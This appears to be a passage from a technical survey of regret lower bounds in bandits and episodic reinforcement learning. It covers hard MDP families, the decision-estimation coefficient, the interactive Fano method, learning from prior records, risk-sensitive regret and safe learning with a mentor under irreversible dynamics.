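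Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling*, avoid searching for confusing MDPs altogether. Before each episode, their algorithm draws one random MDP from its posterior distribution, which describes what the agent should believe given uniform priors and the data so far. If the best policy for the drawn MDP is also optimal in the estimated MDP, the agent plays the policy that looks best. Otherwise it spends the episode exploring with a fixed policy π₀ that the user has chosen in advance. (A small amount of forced exploration, which doesn't affect the leading term, makes the proof easier.)

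The probability of drawing a confusing MDP falls roughly like exp(−I), where I is the smallest divergence that the data have accumulated against any confusing MDP. Exploration therefore becomes rare once I is around ln K, which is as much evidence as the lower bound demands. The regret of the algorithm is at most

ln K × (expected loss in one episode of π₀) / (least divergence that one episode of π₀ provides against any confusing MDP),

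to leading order. The lower bound has the same ratio, minimised over all policies, so the only thing missing is a good choice of π₀.

The choice of π₀ can matter a lot. Suppose each episode is a single pull of one of three arms, which give reward 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. If π₀ pulls the two worse arms equally often, the ratio is 9.8, which is the best possible. If it pulls arm 2 nine times as often as arm 3, the ratio is 49, because the agent keeps losing reward on arm 2 while it gathers evidence about arm 3. Boone and colleagues also assume that the optimal policy is unique, and their bound on the number of episodes in which the agent mistakenly plays a bad policy grows exponentially with S. Whether a practical algorithm can match the lower bound in every episodic MDP is still open.

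For large state spaces, theorists have so far settled for less than K(M). Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, fix only the smallest positive gap, Δ_min, and look for the worst linear MDP with that gap. They prove that for every algorithm there is such an MDP with regret of at least order

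dH³·ln K/Δ_min,

where d is the number of features. Their proof compares pairs of MDPs in which the same action is best in one and not in the other, as in the argument for two arms. It requires K to be at least (dH³/Δ_min²)², which is 1.6 billion episodes for d = H = 10 and Δ_min = 0.5.

They also prove an upper bound for LSVI-UCB++, an optimistic algorithm with nearly optimal worst-case regret. Up to logarithms, it is

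d²H³/Δ_min + d⁶H⁵.

The first term exceeds the lower bound by a factor of d. Zhang, Zheng and Xue show that this factor is unavoidable for a broad class of algorithms, including this one, that add the usual kind of exploration bonus to their estimates, so removing it would take a different way of exploring. The second term doesn't depend on the gap. With d = H = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is the larger of the two unless Δ_min is below 10⁻⁶.

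## What the hard families share

The √T proofs for the bandit, the two-state MDP and the waiting-state family all use the same calculation. An agent plays R rounds, and in each round it tries one of n candidates for the special action. A round without the special action costs g(ε) in regret, and one try of a candidate gives i(ε) nats of evidence about whether it is special. Under the reference measure, the average candidate gets R/n tries, so the agent collects R·i(ε)/n nats about it. The transfer inequality then gives

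average regret ≥ R·g(ε)·(1 − 1/n − √(R·i(ε)/(2n))).

While R·i(ε)/n stays below a constant, the agent can't identify the special action and loses a constant fraction of R·g(ε).

In all three families the cost is proportional to the gap, g(ε) = bε, and the information to its square, i(ε) = cε². The right side is then largest when R·i(ε)/n = (1 − 1/n)²/2, so at the hardest gap the average candidate has received a little under half a nat. The bound at that gap is

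(1 − 1/n)²/(2√2) · (b/√c) · √(nR).

The ratio b/√c compares how much regret a gap causes with how easily the agent can detect it. The table gives each quantity up to constant factors.

| Family | Candidates n | Rounds R | Cost of a miss | Information per try | b/√c | Regret, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | A | T | ε | ε² | 1 | √(AT) |
| Two-state MDP | SA | T | εD | ε²D | √D | √(DSAT) |
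| Waiting-state family | HSA | K | εH | ε² | H | √(H³SAK) |
| Same, without the waiting state | SA | K | εH | ε² | H | √(H²SAK) |

In the two-state MDP, a round is an attempt to repair a broken machine, and the number of attempts is of order T.

For Bartlett and Tewari's maintenance family, the ratio is √δ/α. They chose δ = α², which makes the ratio 1, so the family can't give the factor D_ow they claimed.

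### Where the pattern breaks

For the machine with many switches, the calculation applies to one switch at a time, using a neighbouring MDP as the reference, with n = 2 and R of order T. The d − 1 bounds sum to order d√(span·T).

The argument with confusing MDPs keeps the gap fixed while T grows, and the evidence against each alternative must reach ln T nats instead of staying below a constant. In a bandit with n wrong arms, the regret is then about

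n·b·ln T/(cε).

At the hardest gap, which is of order √(n/(cR)), the fixed-MDP bound becomes (b/√c)·√(nR)·ln T. This is the minimax rate times a logarithm, so the two kinds of lower bound nearly agree at that gap. For larger gaps, the fixed-MDP bound is smaller than the minimax bound.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

This recipe requires finding the family first. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) defines a quantity that one can in principle compute for any class of environments. In each of R rounds, the agent picks a policy π and receives a reward and an observation from a distribution M(π), where M is the unknown model. In a bandit, a policy is an arm. In episodic reinforcement learning, the reward is the episode's total, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the observation is the whole trajectory. Every round starts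 afresh, so the framework does not cover runs without resets.

The decision-estimation coefficient of a class 𝓜 at a reference model M₀ is

dec_γ(𝓜, M₀) = min over p, max over M in 𝓜, of E_{π∼p}[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) − γ·H²(M(π), M₀(π)) ].

Here f_M(π) is the expected reward of policy π in model M, and π_M is the best policy for M. We can read the formula as a game in which the learner has a guess M₀ about the environment and chooses a probability distribution p over policies. An opponent who knows p then chooses the true model M. The learner's regret in one round is f_M(π_M) − f_M(π). The last term measures how well that round's data distinguish M from M₀, and γ sets how much regret each unit of information offsets. A large coefficient means that, whatever p the learner chooses, some model causes a lot of regret while producing data much like M₀'s.

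The information term uses the squared Hellinger distance,

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))², summed over outcomes x.

The squared Hellinger distance between a fair coin and one with bias ½ + ε is about ε², half the KL divergence. Unlike the KL divergence, it is never more than 2. This matters in an example from the same paper, a bandit in which the low-order digits of the special arm's reward encode which arm it is. The KL divergence from the reference is infinite there, and comparing mean rewards would miss the information in the digits. The squared Hellinger distance is a constant that doesn't depend on the gap, and it gives a lower bound of order min{A, T}, up to logarithms. An agent that tries every arm once matches this bound.

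### Its value for a bandit

Let M₀ be the bandit with fair coins, and let the opponent choose among the A bandits with one better arm. Whatever p the learner chooses, its regret averaged over the A bandits is ε(1 − 1/A), and the average information is about ε²/A. Foster, Kakade and colleagues use slightly cruder estimates and get

dec_γ ≥ ε/2 − 3γε²/A,

which equals A/(48γ) at ε = A/(12γ). They also prove an upper bound of A/γ, so the coefficient is of order A/γ. If the agent could see the rewards of all arms after each pull, it would be of order 1/γ.

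Their lemma for general families has the same form as the calculation at the start of this section. If every policy gives information about at most one of n models, and no policy is good for more than half of them, then the coefficient is at least g(ε)/2 − γ·i(ε)/n, where i(ε) is now measured in squared Hellinger distance. When g(ε) = bε and i(ε) = cε², choosing the best gap ε gives a lower bound of (b²/c)·n/(16γ), which contains the square of the ratio in the table.

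### From the coefficient to regret

For the lower bound, let an algorithm run in M₀, and let p₀ be the average distribution of the policies it plays there. No choice of p makes the value of the game smaller than the coefficient, so for some M in the class,

(regret of p₀ in M) ≥ dec_γ + γ·(information that p₀ gives about M).

This inequality concerns the policies the algorithm plays in M₀. A change of measure shows that the algorithm's regret per round in M is of at least the same order, minus a term of order γ times the information. The information terms then cancel, leaving total regret of at least order R·dec_γ.

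The change of measure requires models whose gaps differ from those of M₀ by at most order γ/R. For the bandit, A/γ must therefore be at most of order γ/R, so γ must be at least of order √(AR), which gives a lower bound of the same order. Because the theorem is general, its constant is very small. For ten arms and ten thousand pulls, it guarantees a regret of at least about 0.09, while the direct proof guarantees at least 45.

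The same coefficient also yields an algorithm, which Foster, Kakade and colleagues call Estimation-to-Decisions. In each round it estimates the model from the data so far, uses the estimate as M₀, solves the game for p and draws a policy from p. By the definition of the coefficient, the regret in that round is at most dec_γ plus γ times the squared Hellinger distance between the estimate and the truth. Summed over the run,

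regret ≤ R·dec_γ + γ·Est,

where Est is the total estimation error. For a finite class, a standard estimation method keeps Est below about ln|𝓜|, where |𝓜| is the number of models.

In a bandit, the learner doesn't have to solve the game exactly. It can play each arm with probability

1/(λ + 2γ·gap),

where the gap is the arm's estimated shortfall from the best arm and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For three arms with estimated means 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 and γ = 100, λ is about 1.1, so the agent plays the leading arm about 90 per cent of the time and each of the others about 5 per cent. A larger γ means less exploration.

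### Where the two bounds fail to meet

The upper bound contains an estimation term that the lower bound lacks, and neither bound is always tight. For the A-armed bandit, the true rate is √(AT), which matches the lower bound, while the version of the upper bound that counts possible best decisions instead of models is of order √(AT·ln A). For a linear bandit, where arms are vectors of length at most 1 in d dimensions and the mean reward is an inner product with an unknown vector, the true rate is d√T, which matches the upper bound and exceeds the lower bound of √(dT) by a factor of √d.

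The upper bound is also loose for episodic MDPs. With stage-dependent transitions there are A^(HS) deterministic policies, so the estimation term is of order HS·ln A, and the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of at least order √(HS·ln A). This quantity is about 19 for the example with 18 states, 2 actions and 30 steps. The specialised algorithms in the episodic section show that the lower bound has the correct rate for these MDPs.

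The original bounds also differed in that the upper bound allowed the reference M₀ to be a mixture of models, while the lower bound required it to belong to the class. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, removed this difference with a constrained version of the coefficient, which drops the penalty and allows the opponent only models whose average squared Hellinger distance from M₀ is at most r². Up to logarithms, the regret is at least R times this coefficient at r of order 1/√R, and at most R times its value at r of order √(ln|𝓜|/R). The radius 1/√R is the largest at which two models remain hard to tell apart after a whole run, so it plays the same role as the half nat above.

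A mixture is hard to use as a reference, because an algorithm that does well on every model in the class may do badly on a mixture of them. Foster, Golowich and Han get around this by showing that if some algorithm has regret at most B on the class, then another has regret of order B·ln R on the class with the mixture added. In the variant that scores only the final policy, they use the mixture as a midpoint, finding two models that are close to it, and therefore to each other, such that no single policy does well on both.

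How regret grows with R depends on how the constrained coefficient grows with r. If the coefficient is r·√C for a constant C, regret is of order √(CR). For tabular episodic MDPs, C is at least of order HSA, which gives √(HSAK). Multiplying by H to undo the scaling of rewards gives √(H³SAK) again.

For some classes, regret grows faster than √R. Suppose the arms fill a d-dimensional cube and the mean reward changes no faster than the distance between arms. A bump of height ε must then have a width of order ε, so it can be in about ε^(−d) places. With n = ε^(−d), holding R·ε²/n constant gives ε = R^(−1/(d+2)) and regret of order R^((d+1)/(d+2)), which agrees with the constrained coefficient. For d = 1 this is R^(2/3), or about 460 for ten thousand rounds, compared with 100 for √R.

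Later work changes the information term for other kinds of learners. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) adapts the coefficient to learning without a model of the transitions. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) studies contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a description of the situation before each pull. It replaces the Hellinger term with a measure of how well the learner's distribution covers actions drawn from a competing distribution.

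### Le Cam, Fano and Assouad

Statisticians have three standard ways to prove lower bounds, all older than the coefficient. They apply most directly to passive estimation, where the data don't depend on the learner's choices.

Le Cam's method uses two models chosen so that the losses of any decision in the two models add up to at least 2Δ. If the total variation distance between the two data distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) is V, the worst-case loss is at least (Δ/2)·(1 − V). The proof with two Gaussian bandits uses this method. Its bound depends on A only because the second bandit improves the arm that the algorithm pulls least, so a pair fixed in advance can't give this dependence. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) gets the right dependence on T and the confidence level from a pair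 of two-armed bandits, but needs Fano's method and a family with one bandit per arm to get the factor √A.

Fano's method uses m models, any two of which have losses that add up to at least 2Δ for every decision. Nature picks one of them uniformly at random, and I is the mutual information between the model and the data, which is the average KL divergence from each model's data distribution to their mixture. The average loss is then at least

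Δ·(1 − (I + ln 2)/ln m).

With 1,024 models and 2 nats of information, Fano's lower bound is 0.61Δ. The learner needs about ln m nats to work out which of the m models it faces. When the learner chooses its own data, the mutual information I depends on those choices and is hard to bound. An earlier argument bounded it step by step, but only while each guess had an exponentially small chance of success. In a bandit with A arms, even a random guess is right with probability 1/A. The argument therefore covers only about ln A/Δ² pulls, or 690 for a thousand arms and a gap of 0.1, which is too few to try every arm once. *Evolution of Information in Interactive Decision Making* (2025) handles the later pulls by switching to a different divergence, and gives the first proof of the bandit lower bound from mutual information and Fano's inequality.

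Assouad's method places the models at the corners of a cube {−1, 1}^d and requires the loss to be a sum over coordinates. Two models that differ in one sign form a Le Cam pair for that coordinate, and their losses in it add up to at least 2Δ. If the data distributions of every such pair are within total variation distance V, the total loss is at least (dΔ/2)·(1 − V). The proof for the machine with many switches has this structure, with total regret as the loss.

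The decision-estimation coefficient does not recover the last two methods, because its lower bound compares one reference with one alternative at a time. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, point out that for passive estimation the coefficient gives at best Le Cam's bound. It therefore measures the difficulty of exploring, but not of estimating many unknowns at once.

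### One inequality for learners that choose their data

Chen, Foster and colleagues combine these methods in the interactive Fano method, which uses a prior μ over models, a loss level Δ and a reference distribution Q over complete runs. If a model is drawn from μ and a run is drawn independently from Q, the run contains no information about the model, so its loss in that model is below Δ only by chance, with some probability ρ. Suppose the algorithm instead interacts with the model, and the divergence between its runs and Q, averaged over models drawn from μ, is smaller than the divergence between coins with biases 1 − δ and ρ. Then the algorithm's loss is at least Δ with probability at least δ. The proof applies data processing to the event that the loss is below Δ, which could have probability above 1 − δ only if the average divergence were larger.

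Fano's original method requires the models to be in conflict for every possible decision. Here they need only be in conflict on average over runs from Q, and Q can be any distribution. The divergence can also be any member of a broad class that includes KL, squared Hellinger and total variation. The older methods correspond to different choices:

| Method | Prior over models | Reference Q | Divergence |
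|---|---|---|---|
| Fano | Uniform over m models | Mixture of their data distributions | KL |
| Le Cam | Two models, equally likely | Average of the two data distributions | Total variation |
| Assouad, for each coordinate | Two mixtures of models, one for each sign | Average of the two data distributions | Total variation |
| Decision-estimation coefficient | One model, chosen after seeing the algorithm | The algorithm's runs in M₀ | Squared Hellinger |

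We can apply the method to the bandit with ten arms and ten thousand pulls. Let μ be uniform over the ten bandits, let Q be the distribution of the algorithm's runs when every arm is a fair coin, and set Δ = εT/2. The regret in bandit j is below Δ only if the agent pulls arm j more than half the time. This can happen for at most one arm in any run, so ρ is at most 1/10. As in the averaging proof, we use the KL divergence with Q as the first argument, which is at most 4ε²T/A on average. For δ = ½ this average must stay below kl(0.1, 0.5) ≈ 0.37, so we can take ε = 0.0096. The regret is then at least 48 with probability at least one half. The averaging proof gave a similar bound of 45, but only for the expected regret.

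More recent papers extend this kind of statement. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) derives lower bounds on the loss that an algorithm exceeds with a given probability. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (2026) covers bounded transformations of the loss, including the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

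### Adding the cost of estimation

To supply the term missing from the coefficient, Chen, Foster and colleagues define the fractional covering number

N(Δ) = min over p, max over M in 𝓜, of 1/p(policies within Δ of the best in M).

N(ε) is the average number of guesses that the best blind guesser needs to hit a policy within ε of the optimum in the worst model. If the KL divergence of any model from some fixed reference is at most C in one round, an agent needs at least (ln N(2Δ) − 2)/(2C) rounds to come within Δ of the optimum with probability above one half.

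For a bandit with a million arms and Gaussian rewards of variance 1, this is only about 12 rounds, because the bound assumes that every pull is maximally informative. The decision-estimation coefficient correctly gives order A/Δ². For the linear bandit in d dimensions, ln N is of order d and the coefficient gives d/Δ² rounds, but the true requirement is their product, d²/Δ². Chen, Foster and colleagues show that when the class of models is convex, and under some regularity conditions, the number of rounds needed lies, up to logarithms, between the larger of the two quantities and their product, which is at most the square of the larger. They also recover the d√T lower bound for linear bandits from the interactive Fano method, using an existing bound on the mutual information.

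The covering number also determines which bandit problems an agent can learn. For any set of possible reward functions with Gaussian noise, some algorithm can bring the average regret below every Δ > 0 in finite time if and only if N(Δ) is finite for every Δ > 0. But the bounds on this time that depend only on N and Δ are far apart, since the lower one grows like ln N and the upper one like N/Δ².

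The result for convex classes does not cover tabular MDPs. If a coin flip at the start of each episode decides which of two MDPs the agent faces, the mixture is usually not an MDP, because what happened earlier in the episode is evidence about which one was chosen. The upper bound then depends on the coefficient of the larger, convex class that includes these mixtures, which can be much harder to learn. For one class of problems with hidden states, the number of rounds needed is not polynomial in the original class's coefficient and the logarithm of the number of policies. The sharp results for tabular MDPs still come from the specialised families in the earlier sections. Chen, Chi and colleagues remark in their 2026 monograph that complete characterisations exist only for relatively basic settings.

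## How large the cost of exploring is, and what changes it

For the waiting-state family with 18 states, 2 actions and 30 steps per episode, the earlier proof shows that regret over K episodes is at least about 35·√K. The table shows how this bound grows and compares it with the reward an informed agent earns.

| Episodes K | Hardest gap ε | Regret, at least | Loss per episode | Share of the optimal reward |
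|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 1,120 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.044 | 3,530 | 0.35 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 11,200 | 0.11 | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 0.0044 | 35,300 | 0.035 | 0.4% |
| 100 million | 0.00044 | 353,000 | 0.0035 | 0.04% |

Total regret has no upper limit, but regret per episode falls like 1/√K, so an agent needs four times as many episodes to halve its average regret. If total regret grows exactly like √K, the agent adds as much regret between episodes K and 4K as it did in the first K. Each row describes a different MDP, and on any one of them a good algorithm's regret would eventually grow only like ln K.

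### When nearly all the reward goes

In the waiting-state family, an agent can never lose more than a third of the optimal reward, because even an ordinary choice reaches the good state half the time. A harsher version removes this limit by making every ordinary triple of stage, leaf and action lead to the bad state, and the special triple always lead to the good one. Because there is no noise, one success identifies the special triple, but a failed test rules out only one triple.

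With 160 triples, even the best search fails 79.5 times on average before it succeeds. Each failure loses all 16 units of reward available in that episode, so the search adds about 1,270 to the regret. In a run of only 16 episodes, the agent collects on average about 5 per cent of what an informed agent would.

After the first success, the agent repeats the special triple and loses nothing more. Zhang and colleagues use a deterministic MDP to prove that every algorithm can be forced to lose order SAH² this way, because it has to visit about half of all combinations of state, action and stage. This early loss comes from the number of combinations to try, unlike the √K growth, which comes from noise.

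### From regret to a good policy

Many applications need a good policy at the end and care less about the reward lost while finding it. Regret bounds convert easily in this direction. If regret is of order √(H³SAK), a policy drawn at random from those the agent played falls short by order √(H³SA/K) on average, which drops to x after about

H³SA/x² episodes.

Zhang and colleagues obtain this number, up to logarithmic factors, for every x between 0 and H. In the example, with x = 0.1 (a little over 1 per cent of the optimal reward), it is 97 million episodes, ignoring constant factors.

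The conversion does not work as well backwards. Suppose an agent spends H³SA/x² episodes exploring, loses up to H in each, and then plays a policy within x of optimal for the rest of the run. Its regret is at most of order

H⁴SA/x² + xK.

The best choice of x makes this of order (H⁴SA)^(1/3)·K^(2/3). In the example, over a billion episodes, that is about 580 million, compared with about 31 million for √(H³SAK). An agent with low regret therefore has to exploit what it knows before it has finished learning.

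Environments can even rank in opposite orders under the two criteria, regret and the number of steps needed to find a near-optimal policy. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) points out that a near-optimal policy is easy to find when all the gaps are small. If every policy is within the required accuracy x of optimal, the agent can return any of them without taking a step. Yet the sum of inverse gaps, a common measure of how hard regret minimisation is, becomes very large in such an MDP.

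The requirement of H³SA/x² episodes is also a lower bound, and Domingues and colleagues designed the waiting-state family to prove it. Their theorem concerns an algorithm that decides for itself when to stop. On every MDP, the policy it then returns must be within x of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. For x ≤ H/24, δ ≤ 1/16 and H ≥ 4, and under the same conditions on the tree as before, some MDP makes the expected number of episodes at least

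(1/3456)·(H³SA/x²)·ln(1/δ).

In the proof, the special triple raises the success probability by 2x/G, where G is the number of steps that can give reward. A policy that never plays the special triple therefore falls short by 2x, and a policy is within x of optimal only if it plays that triple more than half the time. Let E_j be the event that the returned policy does this for triple j. No policy can do it for two triples at once, so under the reference measure the probabilities of the n events add up to at most 1. In MDP j, however, E_j must have probability at least 1 − δ. Data processing then gives

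E_0[N_j]·kl(½, ½ + 2x/G) ≥ (1 − P_0(E_j))·ln(1/δ) − ln 2.

Now add up these inequalities over all n triples. The visit counts on the left sum to the expected number of episodes, and the right side is at least

(n − 1)·ln(1/δ) − n·ln 2.

The divergence on the left is at most 16x²/G², and n·G² is of order H³SA, which gives the theorem.

For the example with x = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this argument gives a lower bound of 585,000 episodes, and the printed constant gives 84,000. The expectation is taken in the reference MDP, where every policy is optimal. The agent still has to sample because it must rule out 160 other MDPs in which only one triple is good enough.

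If the transition probabilities are the same at every stage, the bound becomes H²SA/x², again multiplied by ln(1/δ). Earlier work had proved a bound of this size, but Domingues and colleagues were the first to treat transitions that change with the stage. Their proof also covers algorithms that return a randomised policy.

### Records from before the run

The lower bounds assume that the agent starts with no data about its environment. Records from an earlier run would add to the KL divergence before the first step, and the effect is easy to calculate for a bandit. Suppose the agent has m recorded pulls of each of the A arms, taken from the same bandit. The divergence between the reference and bandit j is then (E_unif[N_j] + m)·kl(½, ½ + ε), and the rest of the averaging proof goes through unchanged. It gives

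average regret ≥ (1 − 1/A)²/(4√2) · T/√(T/A + m).

The table applies this to ten arms and ten thousand pulls.

| Recorded pulls per arm | Hardest gap | Regret, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 32 |
| 3,000 | 0.005 | 23 |
| 99,000 | 0.001 | 4.5 |

The agent needs 30,000 records to halve the bound, three times the number of pulls it will make itself. It needs 990,000 records, or 99 times the number of pulls, to reduce the bound tenfold.

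Records often come from an environment that is only similar to the present one, such as a simulator or last year's version of the system. If success probabilities may differ by 0.005 between the two environments, an arm that is 0.005 better today could have been ordinary in the recorded one, and the records would then contain no information about the special arm. The original proof gives a lower bound of about 34 at a gap of 0.005, so even unlimited records can't reduce the bound from 45 to less than about 34, or three quarters of its value. If the difference may be as large as 0.01, the full bound of 45 applies again.

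Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, prove the corresponding bound for episodic MDPs whose transition probabilities are the same at every stage. For every algorithm, some MDP causes regret of at least order

H·min{√(SAK), KHν + K·√(H/τ)}.

Here ν is an upper bound on the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new next-state probabilities at any state-action pair. The quantity τ, which measures coverage, is the largest number of samples that every pair could reach if the agent could freely assign its KH new steps to the pairs with the fewest recorded samples.

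Both terms come from the repairable machine with a crossing probability of order 1/H. If a repair is now ν/2 better than in the records, the agent incurs regret of order Hν each time it fails to choose that repair. The agent chooses a repair on the order of KH times, so the shift alone can add regret of order KH²ν. The other term is the ordinary lower bound with τ samples per repair in place of KH/(SA).

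In a grid world with 16 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the size Wu and colleagues simulate, the records no longer help in the worst case over 10,000 episodes once ν reaches about 0.004, ignoring constants. Over a million episodes, the threshold is 0.0004. Longer runs need more accurate records because the agent can eventually detect finer differences from its own data than from the records.

The MIN-UCB-VI algorithm keeps two optimistic estimates of each action's value and uses the smaller one. One estimate uses only new data, and the other pools new and old data and adds an allowance for the shift. The algorithm's regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when ν is zero. When the old data are shifted, the ν term in its regret guarantee is at least H times the corresponding term in the lower bound, so the paper's description of the bounds as matching is too strong.

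The agent also has to know ν. Wu and colleagues cite a result for bandits showing that, without some such knowledge, no algorithm is guaranteed to improve on one that ignores the records. Their method for an unknown ν has a worst-case guarantee weaker by a factor of H√(SA), which is 160 in the grid world.

Records reduce regret more on one fixed MDP with a clear gap Δ. Each record of a worse action can replace a test that would have added Δ to the regret, provided the shift is small compared with Δ. Wu and colleagues' lower bound for this case subtracts a term proportional to the number of records times Δ.

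### Less noise

The lower bound is smaller when the agent rarely has a chance to gain or lose reward. Zhang and colleagues start from a hard MDP and add a branch without rewards. At the start of each episode, the agent enters this branch with probability 1 − p and the hard MDP with probability p. Only the roughly pK episodes in the hard MDP can give the agent useful information or add to its regret, so the lower bound becomes √(H³SA·pK). With p = 0.01, the lower bound in the example falls from 11,200 to about 1,120.

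The variance of the total reward in an episode is at most pH² here, which lets the bound be stated in terms of variance. The matching upper bound for their algorithm is of order

√(HSAK·Var) + SAH²,

up to logarithms. Var is the smaller of two quantities, each taken for the policy that makes it largest. One is the variance of the total reward in an episode, and the other adds up the variances of rewards and optimal next-state values along the way. In a deterministic environment Var is zero, and only the price of trying everything once remains.

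That term is 32,400 in the example, before constants and logarithms. With a variance of 64, as in the waiting-state family, the first term exceeds it after about 15,000 episodes. With a variance of 1, this takes 972,000 episodes, so in most runs of practical length the number of combinations to try would matter more than the noise.

Li and colleagues isolate the noise in the losses by assuming that the agent already knows the transition probabilities. Let V be the largest total variance of the losses in an episode under any policy, which is at most H/4. Their lower bound is of order √(HSA·V·K), where S counts each state once. Reducing V by a factor of 100 therefore makes the bound ten times smaller.

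When an adversary chooses the losses, the proof uses a device similar to the empty branch, but spread over time. The adversary plays the hard losses for a fraction of the run and then sets every loss to zero. This gives a lower bound of order √(HSA·L*), where L* is the total expected loss of the best fixed policy. One algorithm attains both bounds up to logarithmic factors without knowing V or L* in advance. If the best policy rarely incurs a loss, the agent can recognise bad choices quickly, because any loss is evidence against them.

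### Judging by the worst runs

Expected regret averages lucky and unlucky runs. Someone who will run the agent only once may care more about the unlucky ones. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average regret over the worst fraction 1 − α of runs, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5 per cent.

Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, prove a lower bound on it for α above ¾:

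min{ (H − 1)K/8, ((H − 1)/(2√6))·√(AK·ln(1/(4(1 − α)))) }.

Each MDP in the family has three states. The agent's first action leads to a good or a bad state, where the agent stays until the episode ends. One of the A first actions is better than the others by ε. This action is drawn uniformly at random, and the bound holds even if the agent knows this distribution.

Under the reference measure, with probability at least 1 − 1/A, the agent chooses the special action in at most half of its plays, as in the bandit example of the interactive Fano method. If the special action is truly better, each such run has a regret of at least (H − 1)εK/2. By an inequality close to Bretagnolle–Huber's, this event has probability at least ¼·exp(−2·KL) in the real environment.

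A lower bound on expected regret requires the agent to miss the special action in a large share of runs, so the proof can allow only a fraction of a nat of evidence. If the bound is on regret in the worst 5 per cent of runs, the agent needs to miss the action with probability only 0.05. The proof can then allow more evidence and a larger gap, so each miss adds more regret.

The next table is for ten actions, 30 steps and 100,000 episodes. Its first row comes from the averaging proof for expected regret on the same family.

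| Runs counted | Evidence allowed (nats) | Regret, at least |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4 | 4,150 |
| Worst 5% | 0.8 | 7,510 |
| Worst 1% | 1.6 | 10,600 |
| Worst 0.1% | 2.8 | 13,900 |
| Worst one in a million | 6.2 | 20,900 |

The lower bound on regret grows slowly as the runs considered become rarer and worse. It is 2.8 times as large for the worst one in a million runs as for the worst one in twenty.

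Bongole and colleagues also derive an upper bound from an existing guarantee for UCB-VI. For a fixed number of states, it matches the lower bound's dependence on H, A and K up to logarithms, but it grows like ln(1/(1 − α)), while the lower bound grows like √ln(1/(1 − α)). It is not known which of these two rates is right. The lower bound does not depend on S, because only one state in the family offers a choice that matters.

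### Harm and mistakes that last

Regret measures lost reward, so it reflects harm only if the reward function penalizes it. On the repairable machine of the first section, an agent with consistently low regret has to patch at least about 377 times in a million steps. If each patch had a 1 per cent chance of injuring the operator and the reward ignored injuries, the same agent would cause about four injuries, and the regret curve would not show them. Even a reward function that counts injuries has to fit them into the scale from 0 to 1 per step on which the theorems rely.

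The theorems also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Without this assumption, regret can be proportional to T, as in the first section's example of two unlabelled switches, and delaying the choice does not help. Suppose an agent has a routine that earns ½ per step and a button it has never pressed. In one environment the button leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and in the other to a reward of 0 forever. Until the agent presses the button, the two environments look identical. If it presses after t steps, it loses t/2 in the first environment and (T − t)/2 in the second. These losses add up to T/2 whether the agent presses early, late or never, so its regret is at least T/4 in one of the environments.

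The divergence between the two environments is zero before the press and infinite afterwards, when the information can no longer help. In the recoverable families the agent gathers evidence by giving up a little reward at a time, but here it has to risk all its later reward on a single test.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem and sorts earlier work by how it avoids it. Most theorems assume every error is recoverable. Some measure regret only against what the best policy could still achieve from the states the agent has reached, so an agent that enters Hell counts as a success because every action there is equally bad. Others give the agent a safe policy or a list of dangerous actions in advance.

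The proposed solution is a mentor, such as a human backup driver. At any step, the agent can ask the mentor to show what it would do in the current state. If the mentor knows what the button does, the agent can solve the button problem by asking once. Regret is the mentor's reward minus the agent's, so an agent with a poor mentor can have low regret and still earn little reward.

The agent must also ask for help less and less often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) left open whether an agent can keep both its regret and its number of questions growing more slowly than T when some actions are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues later proved that it can, even with infinitely many states. Earlier guarantees for agents with a mentor required a finite number of states, and the bounds grew in proportion to that number.

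The algorithm first works out what an ordinary learning rule would do in the current state. The agent takes that action if the mentor has previously chosen it in a nearby state, and otherwise asks the mentor. This relies on local generalisation, the assumption that if the mentor's action is safe in one state, the same action is almost as safe in a similar state. Each mistake the agent makes without asking can then raise the risk of disaster only by an amount proportional to the distance it tolerates between the two states.

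The learning rule makes a limited number of mistakes, so a small enough tolerance keeps the total added risk low. For states described by q numbers, Plaut and colleagues set the tolerance to T^(−1/(q+1)), and the total added risk goes to zero as T grows. The agent never needs to see a reward, so the same guarantee holds for every reward function that satisfies the assumption. Plaut and colleagues use this to turn a guarantee against disaster into a guarantee about total reward.

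Over T steps, the number of questions the agent asks its mentor and its regret both grow like T^((2q+1)/(2q+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms, where q is how many numbers the agent needs to describe its situation. Over a million steps this is about 32,000 questions for q = 1 and 530,000 for q = 10, which is more than half of all steps. The agent needs a reliable way to measure how similar two states are, and the mentor's policy must come from a known class that is not too complex. Without local generalisation, the task is impossible even for a simple class.

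### What experiments measured

The hard families make poor test problems. In the waiting-state example, the lower bound is about half the regret of an agent that learns nothing, so in an experiment at that gap even the best possible algorithm could improve on that agent by at most a factor of about two.

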